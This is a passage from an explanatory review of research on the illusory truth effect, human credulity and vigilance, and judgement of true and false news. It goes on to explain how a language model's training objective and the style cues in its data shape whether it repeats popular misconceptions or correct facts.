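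This seems to conflict with the original 1977 study, whose participants judged truth in every session and still showed the effect. The discrepancy is probably due to the delay between sessions, which were weeks apart in that study. Ye and colleagues report that an early truth judgement protects people mainly when the second rating follows soon afterwards, and that the protection fades after about two days. It is unclear how much of the early protection comes from careful thought, because some participants may just remember their rating from a few minutes earlier and repeat it.

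When an experimenter indicates that a statement is false, the effect reverses, and people rate the repeated statement as less true than new ones. These indications included corrections after the statement, unreliable sources and phrases such as "it is unlikely that". The effect was most negative when corrections came at the end of the exposure phase (−1.12) and near zero with simple labels (0.04), but these figures are based on seven and five effect sizes respectively. A label that brings the effect to zero still helps, because it cancels the rise in perceived truth that repetition would otherwise have caused.

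General warnings are less useful. Telling participants that some of the statements are false made no reliable difference, whether the warning came before the first exposure or before the final rating. Participants who take such a warning seriously still don't know which statements to doubt. In some individual experiments, warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it. Many articles did not record whether participants received a warning, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect in the pooled data.

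### How much further repetitions add

Advertisers and politicians repeat claims many times, but almost all earlier experiments had used three or fewer repetitions. Hassan and Barber wanted to know what further repetitions add. In their second experiment, participants saw trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times during a session of about an hour, rating their interest each time. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The analysis covered 57 people, and all the statements were true.

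| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

One earlier exposure raised the average by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by another 0.61. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were not statistically significant. The pattern was similar in an experiment with 51 other participants and up to nine exposures, where the first exposure raised the average by 0.51 points and the next eight together raised it by 0.42.

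Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, and a logarithm fit their data better than a straight line, but the averages flatten even faster than a logarithm would. They added one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the first exposure doubles the count from 1 to 2. The next 26 exposures raise it from 2 to 28, which is 3.8 more doublings. On a logarithmic curve, those 26 exposures would add 3.8 times as much as the first one did, but they added about the same amount, so the first exposure seems to matter much more than a typical later one.

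Heavy repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who placed a claim about microcredit one to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect he was trying to persuade them, which offset part of the gain. Participants in a laboratory task have no comparable reason to suspect a motive behind trivia statements.

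### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that participants knew to be false. They estimated what participants were likely to know, then quizzed them after the experiment. They called the effect "knowledge neglect", a failure to use knowledge that one has. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition matters only when people lack relevant knowledge, so somebody who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal should be unmoved by reading twice that it is the leopard.

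They explained it with a model in which people sometimes rely on the ease of reading a statement even when they have relevant knowledge. The alternative is that people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they find none. Let *K* be the probability that a participant draws on the right knowledge when given the chance, *F* the probability that ease leads to the answer "true", and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when neither decides the matter. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is then

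(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*] if knowledge comes first, and

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G* if ease comes first.

If *K* is 0.8, *G* is 0.5 and repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.1, wrong answers rise from 10 to 11 per cent when knowledge comes first, and from 10 to 19 per cent when ease comes first. Both versions allow some effect on a well-informed group, so finding one doesn't show which version is right. A correct answer on a later quiz doesn't show this either, because participants may not have recalled the fact while rating the statement. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits the model of Fazio and colleagues and its assumption that ease dominates.

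Other findings suggest that knowledge helps when people use it. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe a study in which repetition had a smaller effect on older adults when they knew a claim was false than when the falsehood was unfamiliar. Hassan and Barber cite work in which repetition had less effect on participants who checked statements as they first read them, at least when they knew enough to check them. Professional fact-checkers still show the effect, so expertise alone does not fully protect people from it.

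The way researchers measure belief can also make the effect look small for obvious falsehoods. Fazio and two other colleagues made this argument with a simulation in 2019. Suppose that a person's sense of how true a statement is varies around a typical value with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the person answers "true" whenever it exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that repetition raises every statement's typical value by 0.1. For a statement that starts at 0.5, the share of "true" answers rises from 50 to 58 per cent. For an implausible statement that starts at −0.5, it rises from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent. For an absurd one that starts at −1, the change is too small to notice, because the same boost rarely lifts it over the threshold.

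The same researchers then had about 500 people judge 80 statements, ranging from the absurd to the obvious. Repetition had the largest effect on statements that around half the participants called true. One would expect this pattern if repetition gave every statement the same boost, but it doesn't prove that, because nobody can observe the boost directly. People's answers matter more than the boost for the question of what they accept, and one extra exposure to the claim that the Earth is square barely changes those answers.

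Plausibility also matters when testing whether repetition promotes belief in conspiracy theories. An earlier study by Béna and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy statements, but participants also found the conspiracy statements less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the study with statements matched for plausibility, following a preregistered plan. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the equally implausible "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land". The 296 American participants rated their interest in half of the 72 statements and then rated the truth of all 72 from 1 to 6.

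Repetition raised the average rating for conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91 and for trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Bowes and Fazio conclude that the effect is similar for both kinds of statement, but their data do not rule out a difference. The planned test for one just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.061), a further analysis just reached it (*p* = 0.044), and the study had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. The experiment establishes that one exposure makes conspiracy claims slightly more believable, though the average rating remained on the "false" side of the scale. People who tended to believe in conspiracies gave higher ratings overall, but repetition did not affect them more than others.

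Strong opinions don't clearly protect people from this effect either. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed people who accepted climate science a mixture of claims typical of scientists and of sceptics, then asked for truth ratings 15 minutes later. In two experiments, a single exposure raised ratings of the sceptical claims by 0.48 and 0.63 points on a six-point scale. The rise for scientists' claims was not significantly different. Participants still rated repeated sceptical claims slightly below scientists' claims they had not seen before, so their prior views still mattered. In the first experiment, half of the sceptical claims were factually correct, so accepting one was not always a mistake.

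### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and readers tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from. If this is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in a more legible font or in speech that was easier to understand, even without repetition. Researchers have also reversed the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that people learn to associate ease with truth.

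Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory explains the effect through memory instead. A statement refers to things that a person already has some memory of, and it seems true when those memories fit together. Most people already closely link "student" with "teacher", but not "sailor" with "secretary". Reading a sentence that connects a sailor with a secretary creates a link, and reading it again strengthens the link, so the sentence seems more coherent. In this theory, the stronger links partly cause fluency, so it is compatible with the fluency explanation.

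The two theories can still lead to different predictions. If a second statement uses the same words as the first but contradicts it, the words should be easier to read, but the meaning no longer fits what the reader remembers. A theory based on familiar words alone would predict a higher truth rating, while the referential theory would not. Ye and colleagues excluded studies with contradictory repetitions, so their review cannot test these predictions. They found that paraphrased statements produced an effect at least as large as exact repetitions, although only 16 effects came from paraphrases. That result rules out an explanation based purely on how the sentence looks, but it fits both theories if fluency includes how easily an idea is understood.

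Trusting a familiar claim is often sensible. As Zajdler and Schnuerch point out, people usually meet a true claim more often than any one of its countless false alternatives. Suppose that a fact has one correct version and ten incorrect ones, that speakers give the correct version 60 per cent of the time, and that their errors spread evenly, so that each wrong version comes up 4 per cent of the time. A listener with nothing else to go on hears one version and has a 60 per cent chance of having heard the truth. If a second, independent speaker gives the same version, the chance rises to

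0.6² / (0.6² + 10 × 0.04²) ≈ 0.96.

People who make honest mistakes rarely make the same one, so a version that keeps coming up is probably right. Repetition is weaker evidence if everyone who errs makes the same error. If 60 per cent of speakers give the right version and the other 40 per cent all give the same wrong one, hearing a version from two independent speakers raises the chance that it is right from 60 per cent to only 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. If the second speaker is quoting the first, the repetition adds no evidence. Popular misconceptions such as the ten-per-cent claim have both problems.

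A careful listener would therefore give familiarity less weight where sources are unreliable. Bell and colleagues tested whether people do this by varying the sources in the exposure phase. For one group, 60 per cent of the product claims carried a prominent "Advertising" label and 20 per cent carried a "Study" label. For the other group, the proportions were reversed. Earlier research had shown that people notice and remember such proportions, yet repetition increased belief equally in both groups. People do seem to adjust when warned more directly. In other experiments, participants relied less on familiarity after being told that a large share of the statements had been false, but readers rarely get that information in everyday life.

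## Are people credulous by default?

Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it, but psychologists disagree about whether people believe what they hear by default. Some think people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Others think people check what they hear from the start, even if only lightly.

### Understanding as a kind of belief

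The dispute goes back to the seventeenth century. Descartes thought that people could understand an idea before judging it true or false. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea involved accepting it, and that rejecting it took a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the two accounts against each other in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*.

They compared the mind to a library with a little fiction among millions of factual books. Librarians could put red tags on the fiction and blue tags on everything else, as Descartes's account implies, or tag only the fiction, as Spinoza's implies. Tagging only the fiction saves a lot of work, but an unread novel looks just like a factual book. Once the tagging is finished, both systems identify the same books as fiction. To tell the systems apart, someone has to interrupt the librarians and then ask about a new novel.

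In the first experiment, 35 students believed they were learning Hopi, a Native American language. They read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each followed by the word "true", the word "false" or a blank screen. The supposed Hopi words were nonsense, so participants could judge the statements only by these labels. On some trials a tone sounded just after the label appeared, and participants had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they saw the statements again as questions and answered "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen". In the second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was genuine, again with interruptions on some trials. The table gives the percentage of items that participants identified correctly.

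| | True, not interrupted | True, interrupted | False, not interrupted | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Hopi words | 55 | 58 | 55 | 35 |
| Smiling faces | 60 | 65 | 65 | 35 |

Interruption hardly affected memory for true items but badly damaged memory for false ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. In the language experiment, participants called 21 per cent of the false statements true without an interruption and 33 per cent with one, an increase that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). Correct answers about false statements fell by 20 percentage points, so this increase accounts for only 12 of them. The other 8 came from participants answering "no information" or "never seen", which looks more like forgetting than belief.

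Participants might also have guessed "true" whenever they were unsure, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that when participants misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. If interruption had left participants uncertain, one would also expect them to take longer to answer questions about interrupted items, but they did not. Speed is only an indirect measure of certainty, however, because people can guess quickly.

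People may start from belief only because most of what they hear is true. If so, a warning should let them start from doubt. The experiment with faces tested this by sometimes giving the label before the face. The warning made no significant difference, but each of the 18 women whose data the researchers used saw only one interrupted false smile labeled in advance, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit.

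In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged true and false statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier without judging them. Speed-reading a false statement reduced correct judgements from 83 to 76 per cent, whereas students who judged a statement the first time did better when they judged it again. Gilbert and colleagues take this as evidence that just understanding a statement stores it as true. The illusory truth effect follows the same pattern, since it nearly disappears when people judge a statement on first reading it. Familiarity could therefore explain the glark result even if students did not initially believe the statements.

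Later experiments used material that mattered more. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read about a criminal case and recommend a sentence. The reports included statements, marked as false, that made the crime seem either worse or more excusable. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in numbers crawling past. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, these busy participants recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. The other participants recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years. The false statements influenced the busy participants much more, even though both groups had seen the same labels.

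### A presumption of honesty

Levine reached a related view through research on lying. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people presume others are honest until something triggers suspicion, and that before then the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. In his first experiment on deception, published in 1990, he and a colleague made some participants suspicious, but even they leaned toward believing what they heard. He originally saw this as lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, and he calls it a default because "bias" sounds like a fault.

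Levine's main reasons are that communication needs trust and that most people are honest most of the time. He adds that a few prolific liars tell most lies. Suppose that 95 of every 100 messages are honest. A listener who believes everything is right 95 times. Most people in experiments spot lies only slightly better than chance, and a listener who judges honest and dishonest messages alike with 55 per cent accuracy is right only 55 times. But the trusting listener misses all five lies, and one of them may be a fraud that does more harm than all the other errors together.

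Most experiments on lie detection use a much larger share of lies than people meet in daily life, so a habit of trusting others leads to more errors there. Levine's argument for trusting by default applies to conversation between people who are mostly honest. It is weaker for advertising or anonymous posts, where more messages may be misleading.

### The case for vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that trust on this scale could not survive without constant checking. Listeners want true information, but speakers want to affect the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues therefore think that people evolved a set of checks, which they call epistemic vigilance. People check both the source, such as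 whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and the content, such as whether a claim fits what they already know.

They compare this to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also loosely track where everyone is going, usually without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. On this view, listeners must always be slightly alert, or they would never notice a reason for suspicion. Levine's theory raises the same question, since something has to detect his triggers. A theory of default trust that allows for background monitoring is close to the theory of vigilance.

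Levine and Sperber disagree more clearly about why people are honest. Levine treats honesty as a fact about the world that makes trust reasonable. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners check. Experiments in which people do badly at spotting lies mostly test whether they can read a speaker's manner. Listeners can also compare a statement with other knowledge or remember who has been wrong before, so these experiments are weaker evidence against Sperber than they may seem.

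Children begin to check what others tell them at an early age. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which 16-month-olds noticed when somebody used a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often tried to correct statements they thought were false. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Only at about four did children understand that what a liar told them was false. Preferring kind speakers is a crude check, but it means that even three-year-olds don't simply accept whatever anyone says.

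An account of vigilance must also explain how people can understand a claim without believing it. Suppose Barbara asks Joan to bring champagne to a party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought Joan was badly paid, but he understands Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because only then would the reply answer his objection. He has to work out what would follow if the statement were true, but he may still decide that Barbara is wrong. Sperber and colleagues call this a tentative stance of trust, and they allow that it might make people somewhat more likely to believe what they hear.

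### Challenges to the interruption experiments

The Hopi statements were unusual because participants learned almost nothing when told that one was false. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could still be anything else. A listener with no reason to care might not memorize the correction and might later guess "true" because somebody had asserted the statement. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann also note that most of the evidence for Gilbert's account comes from experiments with fictitious facts.

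Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether it matters how informative a statement is when false. They showed 20 students photographs of people, each with a statement marked true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. Some statements were uninformative when false. For example, learning that somebody does not walk barefoot to work reveals little about them. Others were informative when false, since a person who does not own a television is unusual. Interruption made participants misremember uninformative false statements as true, as in the earlier experiments, but did not have this effect on informative ones.

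That result shows that people can retain a correction that means something to them, even if they are interrupted. They might still have believed the statement briefly and then easily rejected it. A second experiment, with 16 students, tested this more directly. Participants read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when they have just read something related to it. If participants automatically believed every statement, they should have recognised "optimist" equally fast whether the researchers had marked the statement true or left it unmarked. They were faster when it was marked true. Both experiments were small, like Gilbert's, but they make automatic belief in every statement look unlikely.

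Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as belief. *Biased by our imaginings* describes the philosopher Mandelbaum's version of Spinoza's view, in which anyone who reads "dogs are made of paper" briefly believes it. If believing a claim means being disposed to rely on it, a state that lasts a fraction of a second hardly qualifies. Gilbert's account matters for credulity when tiredness or distraction keeps people from correcting the initial belief, as may have happened in the sentencing experiment.

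### Resistance to mass persuasion

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has made the broadest case that people are not gullible. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people check messages against their background beliefs and adjust their trust to a source's competence and goodwill. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) applies the argument to propaganda, advertising and political campaigns, which he thinks mostly fail. According to the magazine UnHerd, which interviewed him, he concludes that Nazi propaganda did not win over most people. He also argues that people profess many strange beliefs without acting on them. Someone may insist that the Earth is flat, for example, without letting that belief affect the rest of their life.

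Companies spend heavily on advertising, which seems to suggest that people are credulous. One reply is that shoppers have little reason to resist a nudge toward one of two nearly identical toothpastes, although their choice matters greatly to the manufacturers. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that responding to such nudges is not gullibility but notes that it leaves people open to manipulation.

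The failure of propaganda is also weak evidence of good judgement. People who ignored every message would resist all propaganda, but they would ignore accurate warnings too. Mercier thinks people reject useful messages, such as those about vaccines, more often than they accept false ones. To test this, researchers need to measure how people respond to both true and false claims.

### How people judge true and false news

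Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined data from 67 research articles in which people rated the accuracy of real-world news, some of it true and some false according to fact-checkers. The 194,438 participants came from 40 countries, although 34 per cent lived in the United States and 54 per cent in Europe. They rated about 20 items each on average, mostly online.

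They used two measures. Suppose that ratings run from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), and let *T* be the average rating of true news and *F* the average rating of false news. Discernment is *T* − *F*, the extent to which people rate true news as more accurate. Scepticism bias compares how far people fall short on each kind. Their error is 1 − *T* for true news and *F* for false news, so

scepticism bias = (1 − *T*) − *F* = 1 − *T* − *F*.

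A positive scepticism bias means that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, and a negative one means the opposite. A group that accepts 50 per cent of true stories and 20 per cent of false ones has a discernment of 0.3 and a scepticism bias of 0.3. A group that accepts 80 per cent of true stories and 50 per cent of false ones has the same discernment, but its scepticism bias is −0.3.

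People distinguished true from false news well. Average discernment was 1.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), about three times the average effect of repeating a statement, and it was positive in 298 of the 303 comparisons. People also erred toward doubt on average, but this scepticism bias was smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39), and positive in 203 comparisons.

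Individuals varied around these averages. Pfänder and Altay could calculate individual scores for 42,074 participants. Of these, 59 per cent showed a scepticism bias, and about 80 per cent rated true news as more accurate than false news overall. The other 20 per cent include some who were unlucky with the few headlines they saw and probably some with poor judgement.

Political loyalty affected how much people doubted news, but not how well they told true news from false. The scepticism bias was about 0.58 for news that went against their politics and −0.20 for news that suited them, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.01 for the latter. A negative value leans toward credulity. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people were too sceptical of their opponents' news and not gullible about their own side's. But the interval only just includes zero, so modest credulity toward friendly news remains quite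 possible.

Doubting true news can do more harm than believing false news because there is more true news. If 190 out of 200 stories are true, a reader with the habits of the sceptical group above would reject 95 true stories and accept 2 false ones, making 97 errors. A reader with the trusting group's habits would reject 38 true stories and accept 5 false ones, making 43 errors. This example supports Levine's point about trust, even though the finding of scepticism supports his critics.

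The finding depends on which stories researchers choose. Most studies took their false news from fact-checking sites, whose staff tend to examine claims that somebody already finds suspicious. Three studies instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 American participants were worse than average at telling true headlines from false ones, and they erred toward belief. These headlines may be closer to what people see on an ordinary day. The evidence that people can tell true news from false is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are too sceptical.

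Asking people to judge accuracy probably makes them more careful, too. In the study by Pennycook and colleagues, participants were far worse at telling true from false when they were deciding what to share. Levine could reply that the question stops people from believing by default, so the experiments measure how people behave once they are on guard. That is a fair point, but it makes his theory hard to test, because most ways of asking people what they believe also prompt them to think about whether it is true.

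### Which claims get through

Both sides agree that people accept most of what they hear and reject some of it. They can both be right about a great many cases if people filter out implausible claims but let plausible ones pass when little depends on them. Suppose a listener thinks that a claim has a probability *q* of being false, would lose an amount *L* by wrongly relying on it, and could settle the matter at a cost *c* in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile when

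*qL* > *c*.

A dinner guest who hears that people use ten per cent of their brains loses almost nothing by believing it, so even a quick search isn't worth the trouble. But for a parent who is about to spend £500 on a course based on the claim, and who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the claim is false, a conclusive check is worth up to £50 of effort.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Interruption affected uninformative corrections but not informative ones. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements. Other evidence fits less well. Macdonald and colleagues found that educators, who have more reason than most people to check a claim about the brain, accepted the ten-per-cent claim almost as often as the general public did. People who had taken many courses on the brain did much better, so relevant knowledge may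 protect people more than having a reason to care. People may also accept a claim when it doesn't matter and never reconsider it when it does. The parent with £500 to spend may have heard the figure at dinner years earlier and now regard it as common knowledge.

A language model that faithfully mirrored people would therefore reject absurd claims, usually tell true news from false, doubt some accurate reports and accept the ten-per-cent figure too readily. It would make mistakes, but it would not be gullible, so the fact that a model learned from human text doesn't show that it is gullible.

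How selective people are also depends on their own circumstances, which a model does not share. The parent can look more closely at the claim because the money is theirs. A model that has learned mainly from people with nothing at stake may treat the claim as casually as they did, even when the person asking is about to pay for the course.

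## How does a language model learn which version of a claim to repeat?

A language model's pretraining data includes some passages that repeat the ten-per-cent claim and others that refute it, without labels showing which are right. The model learns to give each version a probability, which depends partly on how often that version appears and partly on the text around it.

### What the training objective rewards

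In pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the writer's next token. For a given *p*, the penalty is the same whether or not the writer was right.

Suppose that a corpus contains 100 passages answering the same question, 70 with a popular false answer and 30 with the true one. Suppose also that the model cannot tell from the preceding text which answer is coming. If it gives the false answer a probability *q*, its average penalty is

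*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero at *q* = 0.7, where the penalty reaches its minimum of 0.61. The model therefore does best by matching the frequency of each answer. If it gave the true answer a probability of 99 per cent, its average penalty would be 3.23, more than five times as high, and further training would move it back toward the popular error.

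The way software picks tokens can exaggerate the majority view. If a model gives a false answer a probability of 70 percent, software that picks at random according to the probabilities will produce that answer seven times in ten, while software that always picks the most probable answer will produce it every time.

### Why a model need not echo the majority

The preceding text usually offers some clues. Suppose 80 of the 100 passages are forum posts and 20 are encyclopaedia entries, with the answers divided as follows.

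| | False answer | True answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| All passages | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The overall frequencies have not changed, but a model that recognises the style of a passage before the answer can match the frequencies in each group separately. Its average penalty falls from 0.61 to 0.40, so training rewards it for learning the difference in style, even though the objective still contains no term for truth. The model gives the false answer only 10 per cent of the time after an encyclopaedic opening, but 85 per cent of the time after a forum-like one, which is more often than the false answer appears overall.

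A question typed into a chat window may look like neither. If the model gives a weight *w* to the possibility that an encyclopaedic answer follows, the probability of the false answer is

0.10*w* + 0.85(1 − *w*).

If *w* is 0.2, the share of encyclopaedia entries in the corpus, the probability of the false answer is again 70 per cent. It drops below half once *w* exceeds 0.47. Rewording the question could therefore switch the more likely answer from false to true without changing what the model has learned about the subject.

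Style helps a model tell which version of a claim is true only where careful writers disagree with careless ones. If the encyclopaedias had copied the error as often as the forums did, an encyclopaedic opening would still lead to the false answer 85 per cent of the time. In Greenberg's study, the review articles that spread the β amyloid belief were formal and well referenced, so a model could not have discounted them by their style.

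*On Fact and Frequency* (2025), a study of how models classify misinformation phrased with uncertainty, reports that trained models were more likely to classify a statement as "not false" when they rated it as more frequent. The paper compares this to the illusory truth effect. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the correlation isn't necessarily a fault, since true statements are often more common than false ones.

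### How truth can become a usable pattern

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed how a model could go from recognising encyclopaedic style on one question to telling truth from falsehood in general. Sources that are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others and to share features such as a formal style. A model could group these similar sources into a "persona". When the context suggests the truthful persona, the model would favour true answers, even on subjects where it had seen few examples from the source in question.

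To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Alpaca, an early assistant model, as it processed questions from TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions. The classifier predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be true before the model had produced any of it, and was right up to about 70 per cent of the time. That is a modest result, because roughly six in ten of Alpaca's answers were false, so always predicting "false" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

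Their second test was to train Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and then ask it others. An automated judge rated 74 per cent of its answers true, up from 39 per cent before the training. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 10 per cent. Human ratings moved in the same directions. Training on the same amount of ordinary question-and-answer data did not raise the score, so Alpaca had not just become better at answering questions. Since the training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the training seems to have changed Alpaca's general tendency to answer truthfully.

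Part of the gain may come from the fact that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. Beyond TruthfulQA, then, there is stronger evidence that training can make a model generally less truthful than that it can make one generally more truthful.

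Researchers can't rearrange the web to see which of its features matters, so Joshi and colleagues trained models on small sets of arithmetic equations written by invented authors. Each invented operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one corpus, some authors were usually right about every operator and another was usually wrong. In a second corpus, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others. The researchers then tested the models on additional authors, using an operator those authors had never used in training.

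When trained on the first corpus, the model continued a reliable author's equations correctly and an unreliable author's incorrectly. With the second, it had been trained on the true meaning of every operator, but it showed no clear pattern and even favoured false answers for the most reliable author. The model learned which sources to follow in general only when authors who were reliable on one subject were also reliable on others. Reliability on the web does carry across subjects to some extent, but a source can be excellent on most subjects and still repeat a popular error about the brain.

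Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* whether a model could learn to separate true from false statements without relying on style. They start from the premise that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A writer who calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

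The toy data consisted of four-token sequences, each giving two subjects and their attributes, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. In the main experiment, both attributes were correct in 99 per cent of the sequences and random in the rest. A very small network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. At that point it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even when the first was wrong. A linear classifier could not separate the network's internal states for true and false sequences until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less sure of the second attribute after a false first one.

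The network did this by comparing the attribute it had memorised with the one it had just read. When the two matched, their contributions mostly cancelled, leaving a smaller internal signal than when they differed. A standard step then rescaled every signal to the same length, which magnified the prediction of the second attribute after a match.

The delay makes sense because telling true sequences from false ones lowers the network's penalty so little. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is true lowers the penalty on the second attribute by about 0.69 when half of the sequences are false, but by only about 0.06 when 1 per cent are. Consistent with this, the boundary appeared later when false sequences were rarer.

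Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a real model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, behaves similarly. It gave the correct word about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. When they shifted the model's internal states along the direction that separates true from false, the correct word became more likely again, despite the false sentences. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, events labeled as certainly false appeared together about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label means the article presents the event as not having happened, so the article itself may be accurate.

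In the toy data, the "true" attribute is the one that usually appears with the subject. If most passages about the brain gave the ten-per-cent figure, the same mechanism would treat the figure as true and the refutation as the exception. A model could still learn that the figure is unreliable if it came mainly from writers who got other things wrong, but a popular error also appears in passages that are otherwise accurate.

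### Scattered errors and shared errors

If both versions are equally common and style doesn't indicate which is correct, training might still favour the correct answer because errors are less regular. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one corpus, while in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

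Measuring a preference for the correct solution is harder than it looks. Suppose that a random error could take any of 12 forms, about the average in this corpus. A model with no preference would give half its probability to the correct solution and spread the other half over the 12 errors, or about 4 per cent each. A test that compared the correct solution with only one of the errors would then report a strong preference for truth where none existed. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that could have occurred:

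share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + the sum of *P*(error) over all possible errors].

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50 per cent. The table gives average scores for models of four sizes, measured in millions of parameters (the adjustable weights). The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, equal length |
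|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution 59 per cent against random errors, a real but modest preference. In a comparison with just one error, the correct solution would have won 87 per cent of the time. Against a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. Some scores fell slightly below 50 because the false rule's solutions were usually a little shorter and models give shorter strings more probability, not because the models preferred the false rule. The very low scores of the smallest models against random errors are also partly due to a flaw in the measure, since small models waste probability on solutions that never appeared in training, even when the training text contains no errors.

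An earlier version of the paper explained the preference by compression. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a short code for the text, and a model has to memorise random errors one at a time, while a false rule takes up as little space as a true one. If that were the reason, models should be less likely to learn complicated false rules than simple ones. In one test, as the number of constants in the false rule increased from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 56 to 72 per cent when Krestnikov compared it with only the error in the corpus, but fell from 56 to 51 per cent when he counted all possible errors. The apparent support came from the same flaw in measurement, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim and kept compression only as a motivation for the work.

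Predictability seems to matter more than complexity. In a later experiment with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 55 to 57 per cent when the error was chosen at random. It was 43 to 45 per cent when a digit in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn to predict it. Even then, the model usually assigned more probability to the correct solution than to the particular error in the corpus. A share below 50 per cent may therefore reflect less confidence in the right answer rather than a preference for the wrong one.

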